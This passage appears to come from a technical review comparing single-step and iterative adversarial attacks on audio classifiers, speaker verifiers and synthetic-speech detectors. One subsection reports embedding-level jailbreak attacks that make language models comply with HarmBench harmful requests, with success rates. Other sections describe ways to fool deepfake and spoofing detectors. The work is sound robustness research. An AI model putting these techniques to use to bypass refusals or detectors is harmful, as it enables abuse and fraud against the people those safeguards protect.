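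Minimising the max norm directly works badly because it penalises only the largest entry. If one entry is 0.5 and another is 0.499, the search alternates between shrinking one and shrinking the other. The max-norm version therefore penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all entries fall below it.

### One label against a whole transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried a single-step attack on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system. The system computes mel-frequency cepstral features from the waveform and passes them through LSTM layers. For each frame, 50 times per second, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It then merges repeated symbols and deletes blanks to get the text. The loss for a target phrase is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all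 frame-by-frame spellings that reduce to that phrase.

Carlini and Wagner plotted this loss along two straight lines from a recording, one in the FGSM direction and one toward an adversarial example already found by iteration. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off without reaching about 10, the level below which the transcript matches the target. They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the cepstral features and the many LSTM steps.

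When they describe single-step attacks as "not effective on audio adversarial examples", they mean examples that produce an exact target transcript. In the same passage, they report that FGSM causes untargeted errors, though with more distortion than optimisation. They give no success rate for targeted or untargeted single-step attacks. Their conclusion that linearity does not hold for audio is based on one system and a very demanding goal, so it doesn't show that FGSM fails on classifiers that give a clip one label.

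If a target transcript has 40 characters and a single step gets each one right with 90% probability, independently of the others, the whole transcript will be right only about 1.5% of the time. A much weaker step that changes each character with 5% probability will still cause at least one error about 87% of the time. An untargeted attack on a genre classifier is closer to the second case, since any wrong genre counts as a success. These figures are rough because the characters aren't independent. One audio sample can affect several of them, so a single step may also have to give up one character to get another right.

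Their iterative attack succeeded for all ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings. On average, the perturbation's peak amplitude was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 2.8% of it. Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation level by about 0.1 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easier, with perturbations more than 45 dB below the speech.

They also tried a loss like the one in their image attack, which ignores a character once it is correct. This reduced the average perturbation to 38 dB below the recording, but the resulting audio was guaranteed to work only with a simple decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame.

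### Counting the passes

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. FGSM does this once per clip, an attack with k steps does it k times, and R restarts multiply the total by R. Checking the final label takes one more forward pass. If the attack changes the waveform, every pass also includes the preprocessing.

| Attack | Settings | Gradients per input |
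|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 1 |
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | ε = 8 grey levels | 10 |
| PGD on speech, Villalba and colleagues | 10–100 steps, 2–5 starts | 20–500 |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 |
| Speech-to-text, Carlini and Wagner | One run | Up to 5,000 |

DeepFool usually takes few iterations, but with ten genres each iteration needs the gradients of ten scores. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 800 milliseconds per image for DeepFool and 80 for FGSM.

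Early steps tend to lower accuracy more than later ones. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. The first six extra steps lowered it by an average of about one percentage point per step, and the next thirteen by about a third of a point.

The steps of one attack must run in sequence, but different clips and restarts can run in parallel. Carlini and Wagner took about an hour to attack one speech-to-text example on a single graphics card, and reduced this to a few minutes per example by processing ten at once. An hour may not matter to an attacker with one recording, but running time matters more to researchers who test a classifier on thousands of clips or need new attacked clips throughout training.

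### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Spotify researchers Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) try to further reduce the computation needed for the single step. They replace the backward pass with a linear formula that estimates the gradient from the values in one of the network's intermediate layers. They fit the formula beforehand on examples with known gradients. During an attack, the program runs the network only up to that layer, applies the formula, and takes the signs of the result, so it also saves computation by skipping the later layers.

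They tested this on three language models and not on audio. The attack changed the lists of numbers that represent the words of a harmful request, and it succeeded if the model complied instead of refusing. These are the results on HarmBench, a collection of such requests:

| Model | FGSM, exact gradient | FGSM, predicted | Ten-step PGD, exact | Ten-step PGD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
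| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

FGSM's success rate fell by about half on the two Qwen models and by about a sixth on Llama. It ran roughly twelve times as fast on Qwen3-4B, so it produced 4.11 successful attacks per second instead of 0.65, the 532% increase that the paper headlines. The gains on the other two models were smaller. On a second collection, JailbreakBench, with only 50 requests per model, FGSM's success rate fell from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 6% to zero on the other two models.

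In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradients had the correct sign for 59% to 65% of the entries. Ilyas and colleagues fooled an image network on most photographs with a similar share, 60%. Using predicted gradients weakened PGD much more than FGSM, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors build up from step to step. The prediction therefore works worst for iterative attacks, where it could save the most backward passes.

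Fitting the formula also took between 159 and 260 seconds in that test, so the method became faster overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples. A new model or a different kind of input may require a new fit. Audio classifiers are often much smaller than these language models, so their backward passes already take little compute, and the method would probably save time only in large-scale testing or training.

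## Measured strength of one step against many

When researchers run FGSM and an iterative attack on the same audio classifier, the iterative attack is almost always stronger. It is harder to say how much stronger, because many experiments gave the two attacks different budgets or goals.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both attacks should use the same trained network and clips, and change the same array. They should also have the same goal, either any wrong label or a chosen one, and the same limit on the perturbation, either an equal ε or an equal SNR.

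Two attacks with the same ε can add different amounts of noise. On a waveform, the RMS of an FGSM perturbation is about ε, while repeated steps can leave many samples short of the limit. If an iterative attack's changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, their RMS would be ε/√3, which is 4.8 dB quieter. Louder noise therefore doesn't explain why an iterative attack does better than FGSM at equal ε.

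The comparison also depends on the attack settings. Joshi and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM at the same budgets, with BIM steps of ε/5 and runs of 7, 50 and 100 steps. A sample needs five such steps to reach the limit, so even the shortest run allows two more. With sensible settings, an iterative attack should rarely do worse than FGSM at the same ε, since the attacker can keep the FGSM result whenever it has the higher loss. Testers should also tune FGSM by trying smaller steps within the budget, because a large step can overshoot. This takes extra forward passes but no extra gradients.

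Attacks often use different losses too. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the Carlini–Wagner loss in PGD, which changes the loss while keeping PGD's limit on the perturbation.

DeepFool and the usual Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on its size. Suppose the labels of four clips change at max norms of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01. With ε = 0.003, a perfect fixed-budget attack changes two of the four labels, a success rate of 50%. A perfect minimum-perturbation attack changes all four, a success rate of 100%, with an average max norm of 0.00425. Both results describe the same classifier correctly, but comparing their success rates can't show which attack is better.

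Perturbation size can differ greatly between attacks. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), the max-norm Carlini–Wagner attack had an average SNR about 30 dB higher than FGSM and PGD, so the RMS of its perturbations was about 1/32 of theirs. FGSM and PGD had budgets of 0.0005 to 0.005, and neither method minimizes the perturbation within its budget.

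One conclusion carries over between the two kinds of attack. If FGSM fails on a clip but a minimum-perturbation attack finds an adversarial example within FGSM's budget, then FGSM missed an example that existed.

### Detectors of synthetic speech

The 2025 benchmark *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* covers twelve detectors, six that take waveforms and six that take spectrograms, and five collections of real and fake speech. These are the average AUCs of the waveform detectors, where 0.5 is guessing:

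| Attack | Settings | ASVspoof 2019 | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Random noise | Standard deviation 0.001–0.05 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.001–0.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| PGD | ε = 0.003–0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Carlini–Wagner | No fixed budget | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | No fixed budget | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The ASVspoof 2019 column is more informative because the detectors were nearly perfect on that dataset before the attacks, while on one of the newer collections they started at only 0.58.

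PGD did far more damage than FGSM, but their perturbation budgets were unequal and the benchmark gives only one score per attack. If each score is an average over all the settings, PGD's lead is more impressive, because its mean ε was only 0.023 and FGSM's was 0.072. If the scores come from the smallest settings, PGD had three times FGSM's budget. The distortion measurements don't show which settings the scores come from. FGSM with ε = 0.001 can cause a mean squared error of at most 0.000001 on a waveform, but the benchmark lists 0.0017 to 0.0098 for that setting, so the error was presumably measured on some other array.

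The comparison with noise has a similar problem. FGSM lowered AUC further than random noise did, but its largest perturbations had four times the RMS of the loudest noise.

FGSM was also misleading about which detectors were robust. One detector had an average AUC of 0.62 under FGSM, the best of the six, and the benchmark lists it as one of the two more robust waveform detectors. Under PGD its AUC was 0.05, about as low as the weakest detectors.

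Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool may be effective attacks even though AUC is high under them. Suppose an attacker alters only the fake clips and moves each one just past the detector's threshold. The detector then accepts every fake, but most real clips still score higher than the fakes, so AUC stays high. The Carlini–Wagner settings are also unclear. The benchmark's listed values for the constant c include 0, which removes the term for changing the label and leaves the attack minimising only the size of the perturbation.

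On the spectrogram detectors, the average AUC was between 0.35 and 0.37 under all four attacks. One might conclude that a single step is enough there, but these numbers have serious problems:

- On one collection, every detector has exactly the same AUC and equal error rate under all four attacks.
- The AUCs for CQTNet, one of the six detectors, match the average of the other five, so they may not be separate measurements.
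- One entry for FGSM pairs an AUC of 0.52 with an equal error rate of 0.24, which is impossible. At that error rate, some threshold has 76% of real clips on one side and 76% of fake clips on the other. At least 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58% of the pairs are then in the right order, so AUC must be at least 0.58.

The spectrogram results therefore can't support any conclusion about one step against many.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) uses the same PGD budget, ε = 0.005, against three detectors. It then tunes the number of steps for each detector until the success rates are similar. Twenty steps fooled AASIST, a widely used detector, on 94.0% of the attacked clips. Tuning the steps this way is sensible for testing a defence, which is the paper's purpose, but it makes the success rate partly the researchers' choice. The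 number of steps is therefore a better indication of how hard each detector was to fool.

### Four tests at the same budget

The best recent comparison comes from Bhattacharya and colleagues, who used FGSM and ten-step PGD as baselines for their own attack. Both baselines used ε = 0.01 on the waveform. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, this gives an SNR of about 14 dB under FGSM. They attacked three kinds of network: the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), the convolutional network CNN14, and ECAPA-TDNN, which is used to tell whether two recordings have the same speaker.

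| Task | Network | Clean accuracy | After FGSM | After PGD | FGSM's share of PGD's damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 spoken words | AST | 98.37% | 91.12% | 54.35% | 16% |
| 10 city noises | CNN14 | 86.22% | 48.50% | 43.06% | 87% |
| 10 urban scenes | CNN14 | 76.65% | 13.31% | 6.59% | 90% |
| Same speaker or not | ECAPA-TDNN | 99.66% | 90.68% | 0.38% | 9% |

The last column shows the accuracy lost under FGSM divided by the accuracy lost under PGD. On the two CNN14 classifiers, one step caused most of the accuracy loss that ten steps caused. On the speaker network, someone who tested only with FGSM would have reported over 90% accuracy, even though ten steps of PGD defeated the system almost completely.

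The transformer and CNN14 differed in task and clips as well as design, so the gap on spoken words may not come from the curvature of the transformer's attention layers. The largest gap was also on a network that isn't a transformer. Training both designs on the same recordings could separate these causes.

The small gap on urban scenes is partly a floor effect. FGSM had already lowered accuracy to 13.31%, so PGD could not lower it much further. At a smaller ε, the gap could be wider. A floor effect does not explain the gap on city noises, because PGD left 43.06% of those clips correctly classified.

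PGD was probably weaker than it could have been, because its step size was also 0.01. With steps as long as the whole budget, it may jump back and forth, as BIM did in the two-input example. The Carlini–Wagner attack left only 4.70% accuracy on city noises, which suggests that PGD had room to improve, although Bhattacharya and colleagues list no max-norm limit for that attack, so its perturbations may have been larger. The PGD results are best read as upper limits on the accuracy a well-tuned ten-step attack would leave.

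The extra steps add less time than you would expect from the number of gradients. On the three classifiers, FGSM took between 0.7 and 1.9 seconds per clip, and PGD took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Work that both attacks do once, such as preparing the clip, may account for much of FGSM's time. On the speaker network, PGD took about 25 times as long as FGSM, at 2 seconds compared with 0.08.

### Reaching a chosen label

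FGSM did much worse in the targeted versions of the same tests.

| Task | FGSM reached the chosen label | PGD reached the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 35 spoken words | 3.63% | 12.63% |
| 10 city noises | 12.16% | 30.21% |
| 10 urban scenes | 14.67% | 77.27% |
| Accepted as a chosen speaker | 2.06% | 12.43% |

The urban scenes show the difference most clearly. Under targeted FGSM, the classifier labeled only 15.27% of clips correctly, but it gave only 14.67% the chosen label. The other 70% received a label that was neither correct nor chosen. The single step therefore caused many errors but produced the chosen label only slightly more often than the roughly 9.4% expected if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

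PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so if the first step raises the score of some third label, a later step can lower it again. On urban scenes, accuracy was about the same under both targeted attacks, 15.27% and 11.91%, but PGD reached the chosen label five times as often.

### Speaker identification

In *FoolHD*, Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) also ran FGSM and an iterative attack at the same ε as baselines for their own method. They trained the target, an x-vector network (a common design for recognising speakers), to tell 250 people apart, and it identified the speaker correctly in 98.3% of 2,500 four-second recordings.

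With ε = 0.004, FGSM lowered accuracy to 36.9%, and ten-step BIM lowered it to 0.4%. An attack counts as successful if it changes the network's original label, and BIM did this for every recording. Accuracy can still be above zero because the network had misidentified a few speakers before the attack, and changing a wrong label can produce the right one.

BIM's recordings also scored slightly better on sound quality, with an average PESQ of 3.36 against 3.21 for FGSM. On a second measure, a neural network trained on people's judgements of how different two recordings sound, BIM scored 1.05 and FGSM 1.29, where lower is better. The scores varied so much between recordings that neither difference means much for a single clip. Still, BIM did more damage without making the sound worse, as one would expect if many of its samples stop short of the limit.

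FoolHD uses its extra computation to improve the sound. It trains a small network for 500 rounds to alter the recording, with a loss that penalises changes in features modelled on human hearing. It changed 99.6% of labels, almost as many as BIM, with an average PESQ of 4.37.

This experiment and the ECAPA-TDNN one both concern speakers, but FGSM left 36.9% accuracy at ε = 0.004 in one and 90.68% at ε = 0.01 in the other. Part of this difference may arise because identifying one of 250 speakers is harder than comparing two recordings. Ten steps left less than 1% in both, so high accuracy under FGSM doesn't by itself show that a speaker recognition system is robust.

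### Noise, one step and the smallest change

Subramanian and colleagues published an early comparison in 2019. They tested each attack on five networks with 246 clips, six from each of 41 sound classes, for a total of 1,230 attempts per attack. They gave FGSM and white noise the same average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

| Attack | Labels changed | Average SNR in the summary | Average of the five networks' SNRs |
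|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 21.14% | 20.00 dB | – |
| FGSM | 31.14% | 19.99 dB | – |
| DeepFool | 99.99% | 41.81 dB | 50.0 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.51% | 46.23 dB | 51.1 dB |

The summary contains some mistakes. Its SNR for DeepFool exactly matches the value for the raw-audio network, while the average across the five networks is about 50 dB. Its SNR for Carlini–Wagner is about 5 dB below the average for that attack's five networks. A success rate of 99.99% is impossible with 1,230 attempts, since a single failure lowers the rate to 99.92%. These mistakes don't change the order of the attacks.

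The percentages correspond to 260 changed labels for white noise and 383 for FGSM at the same SNR. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is small for an attack that uses the network's gradient, since white noise changed about two thirds as many labels.

DeepFool's perturbations had about 1/32 of FGSM's RMS and changed nearly every label. So for most of the clips on which FGSM failed, a much quieter perturbation would have worked. FGSM's budget was large enough, but a single step of that size in its chosen direction usually missed the adversarial examples that existed. The comparison would be stricter if it used the max norm, because a perturbation with a small RMS can still have high peaks. Testing FGSM at 30 or 40 dB would also help, because a shorter step would follow the gradient more closely.

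The attacks also differed in how much probability the networks gave the new label. The average was 0.71 after Carlini–Wagner, 0.35 after DeepFool, and 0.31 after FGSM. DeepFool's average is low because the attack stops just past the decision boundary.

The raw-audio network needed the loudest perturbations under both iterative attacks, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that such networks might be more robust. The comparison that best isolates the effect of the input supports this suggestion. Under DeepFool, the same basic design had an average SNR of 55.42 dB with log-mel input and 41.81 dB with raw audio. But this is only one pair of networks, and the logarithm may make the log-mel version easier to attack by amplifying quiet sounds.

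The reported SNRs for targeted attacks look doubtful. For Carlini–Wagner attacks between six musical instruments, the SNR averaged 93 to 109 dB. That makes the perturbations about 50 dB quieter than those of the untargeted attack, even though forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error. Saving the clip as a 16-bit file would mostly erase perturbations at 100 dB. The averages may be so high because they include failed attempts that barely changed the clip.

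### False alarms and hidden gunshots

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras attacked a network that detects gunshots and car crashes among ordinary city sounds. The network takes log-mel spectrograms as input and was right 99.1% of the time before the attacks. All the attacks were targeted and changed the spectrogram directly.

One group of attacks was meant to cause false alarms by making ordinary sounds look like a gunshot or crash. FGSM and PGD, which change all the cells, had similar success rates, and neither improved much as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A saliency-map attack, which repeatedly selects a few influential cells and changes only those, had the highest success rate, at almost 100%.

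Hiding a real gunshot or crash was much harder. FGSM was the most successful attack here, but it worked only about 15% of the time even at ε = 1. If ε applies to the network's standardised inputs, a step of that size moves each cell by a full standard deviation. Ntalampiras suggests that sudden, loud events are inherently difficult to smooth away. The attack has to weaken a strong pattern across many cells at once, whereas causing a false alarm only requires adding something that the network classifies as an event.

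This is a rare case of FGSM beating PGD, but the measured perturbations cast doubt on the comparison. PGD made the largest perturbations of the four attacks. If FGSM had changed every cell by the full ε, no attack with the same ε could have had a larger average change. FGSM may have left many cells unchanged because their gradients rounded to zero, or the two attacks may have had different limits. In either case, the result doesn't show that extra steps weaken an attack.

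### Attacks with no cap on ε

Esmaeilpour and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-18, an image network, which they trained on three kinds of spectrogram: STFT spectrograms, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), and spectrograms from the discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which analyses high frequencies over shorter stretches of time than low ones. For each attack they report a fooling score, where 1 is the best possible, and the number of gradients it needed per batch of clips.

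The paper reports results for 27 combinations of sound collection and spectrogram settings, including the wavelet results in its earlier version. The table gives the average for each kind of spectrogram. BIM here means the version that runs for a fixed number of steps.

| Spectrogram | FGSM score | BIM score | BIM gradients | Carlini–Wagner gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.957 | 0.952 | 328 | 2,329 |
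| STFT | 0.977 | 0.968 | 348 | 2,344 |
| DWT | 0.935 | 0.940 | 741 | 4,460 |

FGSM scored higher than BIM in 18 of the 27 combinations, although it used only one gradient each time. According to the paper, FGSM also had the harder goal, because it had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen label, while any wrong label was enough for BIM.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues set no fixed maximum for the step size, so FGSM's step could keep growing until it fooled the classifier, which probably explains the result. Without knowing the size of each attack's perturbations, we can't tell from the scores whether one step is as strong as hundreds. The scores show only that one step can fool these networks if its size is unlimited.

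The gradient counts have a similar weakness as a measure of robustness, because they depend on the attack's step size and stopping rule as well as on the network. Esmaeilpour and colleagues consider it an advantage of wavelet spectrograms that attacking them takes about twice as many gradients, but twice the computation is a minor obstacle for an attacker who still succeeds almost every time.

They also report that more accurate classifiers were easier to fool. That was often true when they changed the settings of one kind of spectrogram, but between different kinds, the less accurate network can be easier to fool. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, the best wavelet network had 94.70% accuracy and an FGSM score of 0.940, while the best MFCC network had 71.25% and 0.991.

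### The results side by side

The table puts these experiments together with the genre classifier of Koerich and colleagues. The results are accuracies unless the row says otherwise.

| Task and source | Array changed | Limit on the perturbation | Iterative attack | No attack | FGSM | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveform | ε = 0.01 for both | PGD, 10 steps | 98.37% | 91.12% | 54.35% |
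| City noises, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveform | ε = 0.01 for both | PGD, 10 steps | 86.22% | 48.50% | 43.06% |
| Urban scenes, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveform | ε = 0.01 for both | PGD, 10 steps | 76.65% | 13.31% | 6.59% |
| Same speaker or not, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveform | ε = 0.01 for both | PGD, 10 steps | 99.66% | 90.68% | 0.38% |
| 250 speakers, Shamsabadi and colleagues | Waveform | ε = 0.004 for both | BIM, 10 steps | 98.3% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
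| Ten music genres, Koerich and colleagues | Mel spectrogram | Unequal noise in their STFT test | BIM | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Synthetic speech (AUC), *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* | Waveform | ε = 0.001–0.2 for FGSM, 0.003–0.06 for PGD | PGD | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Sound events (labels changed), Subramanian and colleagues | Waveform | 20 dB for FGSM, none for DeepFool | DeepFool | – | 31.14% | Over 99% |
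| Hiding gunshots and crashes (success rate), Ntalampiras | Log-mel spectrogram | ε up to 1, possibly unequal in practice | PGD | – | About 15% | Lower |
| Environmental sounds (fooling score), Esmaeilpour and colleagues | STFT spectrogram | No cap | BIM, about 350 gradients | – | 0.977 | 0.968 |

Only the first five rows compare FGSM with an iterative attack at an equal ε. The comparison within each row is fair, but the rows differ in task and network, so they don't rank the classifiers. In all five, the iterative attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and the difference ranged from 5 percentage points on city noises to 90 on speaker verification. Because that range is so wide, a classifier's accuracy under FGSM can't be used to estimate its accuracy after ten steps. All five rows also involve attacks on waveforms, so they don't show how large the difference is when the attacker changes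 the log-mel array directly.

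## Transfer to unseen classifiers and playback through air

Some attackers have to use a substitute network's gradients, and others have to play the sound through a loudspeaker instead of submitting a file. In both cases, the attacker computes the perturbation from one system's gradient and applies it to a different system.

### Why mistakes carry over

Networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to put similar boundaries between the classes, so a step across one network's boundary may also cross another's. The earlier linear classifier shows how much similarity an attacker needs. It has 27,584 weights of ±0.001, and FGSM with ε = 0.05 lowers its score by 1.38. If the attacker takes the signs from a substitute model and 55% of them match the target's, the score falls by only a tenth as much, 0.138. That is still about 17 times the standard deviation of the change from random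 signs, but it is too small to flip the label of a clip with a score of 0.7. To flip it, the attacker would need about 75% of the signs to match or, with 55% matching, an ε about five times as large.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarity between detectors affects transfer, using 60 detectors of fake images. Transfer was significantly higher when the two detectors shared a network design, pretraining or training data. The average success rate across source networks was only 7.21% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 19.52% under a version of Carlini–Wagner. An ideal attacker who could combine many sources and both attacks would reach 64.48%, even if no source shared the target's exact backbone or training data.

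Transfer between audio classifiers also depends on the input representation. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less between networks trained on MFCCs than between those trained on STFT or wavelet spectrograms.

### Fitting the details of one network

The claim that single-step attacks transfer best comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They used four ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs using one network, with ε at 16 grey levels, and tested them on the others. Their transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the first network that also fool the second.

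These are the averages over the source networks and the twelve pairs:

| Attack | Errors on the source network | Transfer rate | Errors on the other network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit to one network's weights. In this explanation, the gradient at the clean image reflects broad patterns that several networks have learned, while later steps increasingly exploit quirks of that one network.

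The transfer rate exaggerates FGSM's lead over BIM. FGSM fools the source network on fewer images, and those are probably hard for any network to classify, so a larger share of them transfer. The last column avoids this selection effect by counting every image, including the roughly one in five that the networks misclassify without an attack. By that measure, FGSM leads by only about five percentage points.

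### Momentum and several source networks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, accept that plain iteration overfits, but they keep the iteration and change the steps. Their attack, MI-FGSM, adds up the gradients from all the steps so far:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

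The division gives every gradient the same total size, and μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. With μ = 1 they all count equally, so a gradient that changes sign at one step can't easily reverse the direction.

Dong and colleagues tested ten-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16. They also attacked three networks at once by averaging their pre-softmax scores, then tested the resulting images on a fourth. The table gives average success rates over their four normally trained networks.

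| Attack | Source network | One source, another network | Three sources, a fourth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 29% | 40% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 24% | 58% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 52% | 79% |

With one source network, FGSM transfers slightly better than BIM, and BIM's transfer gets worse as the number of steps rises from one to ten. With three source networks, BIM transfers better. This fits the overfitting explanation, because a perturbation that has to fool three networks can't depend on the quirks of one. An attacker can therefore avoid the problem by using more source networks instead of going back to a single step.

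On newer image tasks, even plain iterative attacks can transfer better than FGSM. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that PGD fooled a different model on 89.8% of images and FGSM on 56.5%. When the training data also differed, the rates were 66.7% and 49.2%.

### Detectors of synthetic speech

The most direct audio test comes from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*. They trained three detectors on ASVspoof 2019 speech. LCNN-big, with 10 million weights, and LCNN-small, with 0.51 million, are convolutional networks of similar design. SENet12 has a different convolutional design and 0.48 million weights. All three take a log power spectrogram of 863 × 600 cells as input.

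The attacks changed each spectrogram cell by up to ε, and the program then rebuilt the sound using the original phase. PGD used five random starts, and its steps totaled ε.

Liu and colleagues measure the damage by the equal error rate, which is 50% for random guessing. A rate near 100% means the detector scores nearly all fakes as more genuine than real speech.

These are the equal error rates when the attacker has the target's own gradients:

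| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

At ε = 5, FGSM reduces the detectors to guessing, while PGD reverses most of their decisions.

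Liu and colleagues publish the transfer results as curves, without a table. PGD produced a higher equal error rate than FGSM in a large share of the transfer settings, contrary to the overfitting argument. Examples made on LCNN-big degraded the two small detectors more than examples made on those detectors degraded LCNN-big. LCNN-big's examples also worked better on LCNN-small than on SENet12, as expected from the similar design of the two LCNNs. All three detectors took the same kind of input and were trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown commercial system.

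Five listeners compared 50 pairs of original and PGD-attacked clips at ε = 5 and matched the reference clip correctly 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing. This is surprising for such a large perturbation budget, which equals 5 dB per cell if the spectrogram is in decibels and about 22 dB if it holds natural logarithms of power. The spectrogram's windows overlap by more than 90%, so converting it back to sound may have averaged out much of the perturbation.

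### Speakers, datasets and features

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) used only FGSM in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, so their results show how well a single-step attack transfers but not whether more steps would transfer better. Their LSTM network decides whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker by comparing it with that speaker's earlier recordings. They trained versions of the network on two speech datasets, YOHO and NTIMIT, with either mel spectrograms or MFCCs as input.

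| Gradient from | Target | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, FGSM | Impostors accepted, clean | Impostors accepted, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel | Same network | 85.50% | 37.50% | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO, MFCC | Same network | 87.50% | 25.75% | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT, mel | Same network | 84.26% | 24.40% | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | Same network | 82.14% | 10.20% | 1.73% | 82.08% |
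| YOHO, mel | YOHO, MFCC | 81% | 62.25% | 16% | 46% |
| NTIMIT, mel | YOHO, MFCC | 81.55% | 58.93% | 12% | 46% |

In the last row, both the training data and the features differ, yet the target accepts almost half of the impostors. The drop in accuracy is less than half as large as in the white-box tests, partly because the transferred attacks were converted to sound with Griffin–Lim, while the white-box attacks edited the network's input directly. Kreuk and colleagues rebuilt the clean clips in the same way, so the conversion alone can't explain the remaining drop in accuracy. They did not test random noise of the same size.

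Listeners could barely tell the attacked clips from the clean ones. They were right 54% of the time over 50 pairs, with eight listeners per pair. However, both clips in each pair had gone through Griffin–Lim, whose distortion may have hidden the perturbation.

A speaker identification experiment by Travers and colleagues gives the clearest evidence in audio for the single-step attack. They computed perturbations on SincNet, which takes raw samples, and ran the saved audio on Vggvox, which takes spectrograms. FGSM could lower Vggvox's accuracy from 93% to zero, and it transferred better than 100-step PGD. The same was true when the target was an x-vector network with MFCC input. But the best transfer attack needed perturbations 10 to 100 times larger than a white-box attack on the same target.

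Transfer between synthetic singing detectors depends heavily on the choice of iterative attack. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) tested three detector designs, each with eight pretrained speech networks. PGD and MI-FGSM transferred poorly. MI-FGSM, which adds only momentum, transferred less well than it had on ImageNet, and its success rate fell to 12.71% in one combination. VMI-FGSM, a variant that also corrects each gradient using the gradient's variance at the previous step (*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, 2022), averaged 76.28%. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 75.81%, although the overfitting argument would predict poor transfer for it.

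### Number of steps or louder noise?

At the same ε, FGSM usually makes a louder perturbation than BIM or PGD, and this alone can improve transfer. If an iterative attack spreads its changes evenly between −ε and ε, their average size is ε/2. On a linear target whose weights all have the same size, such an attack would move the score half as far as FGSM, even if its signs matched those of the target's weights as often as FGSM's did.

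Perturbation size strongly affects transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source network rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other network rose by more than 20%. Dong and colleagues concede that momentum may help partly because it increases the perturbation's Euclidean length.

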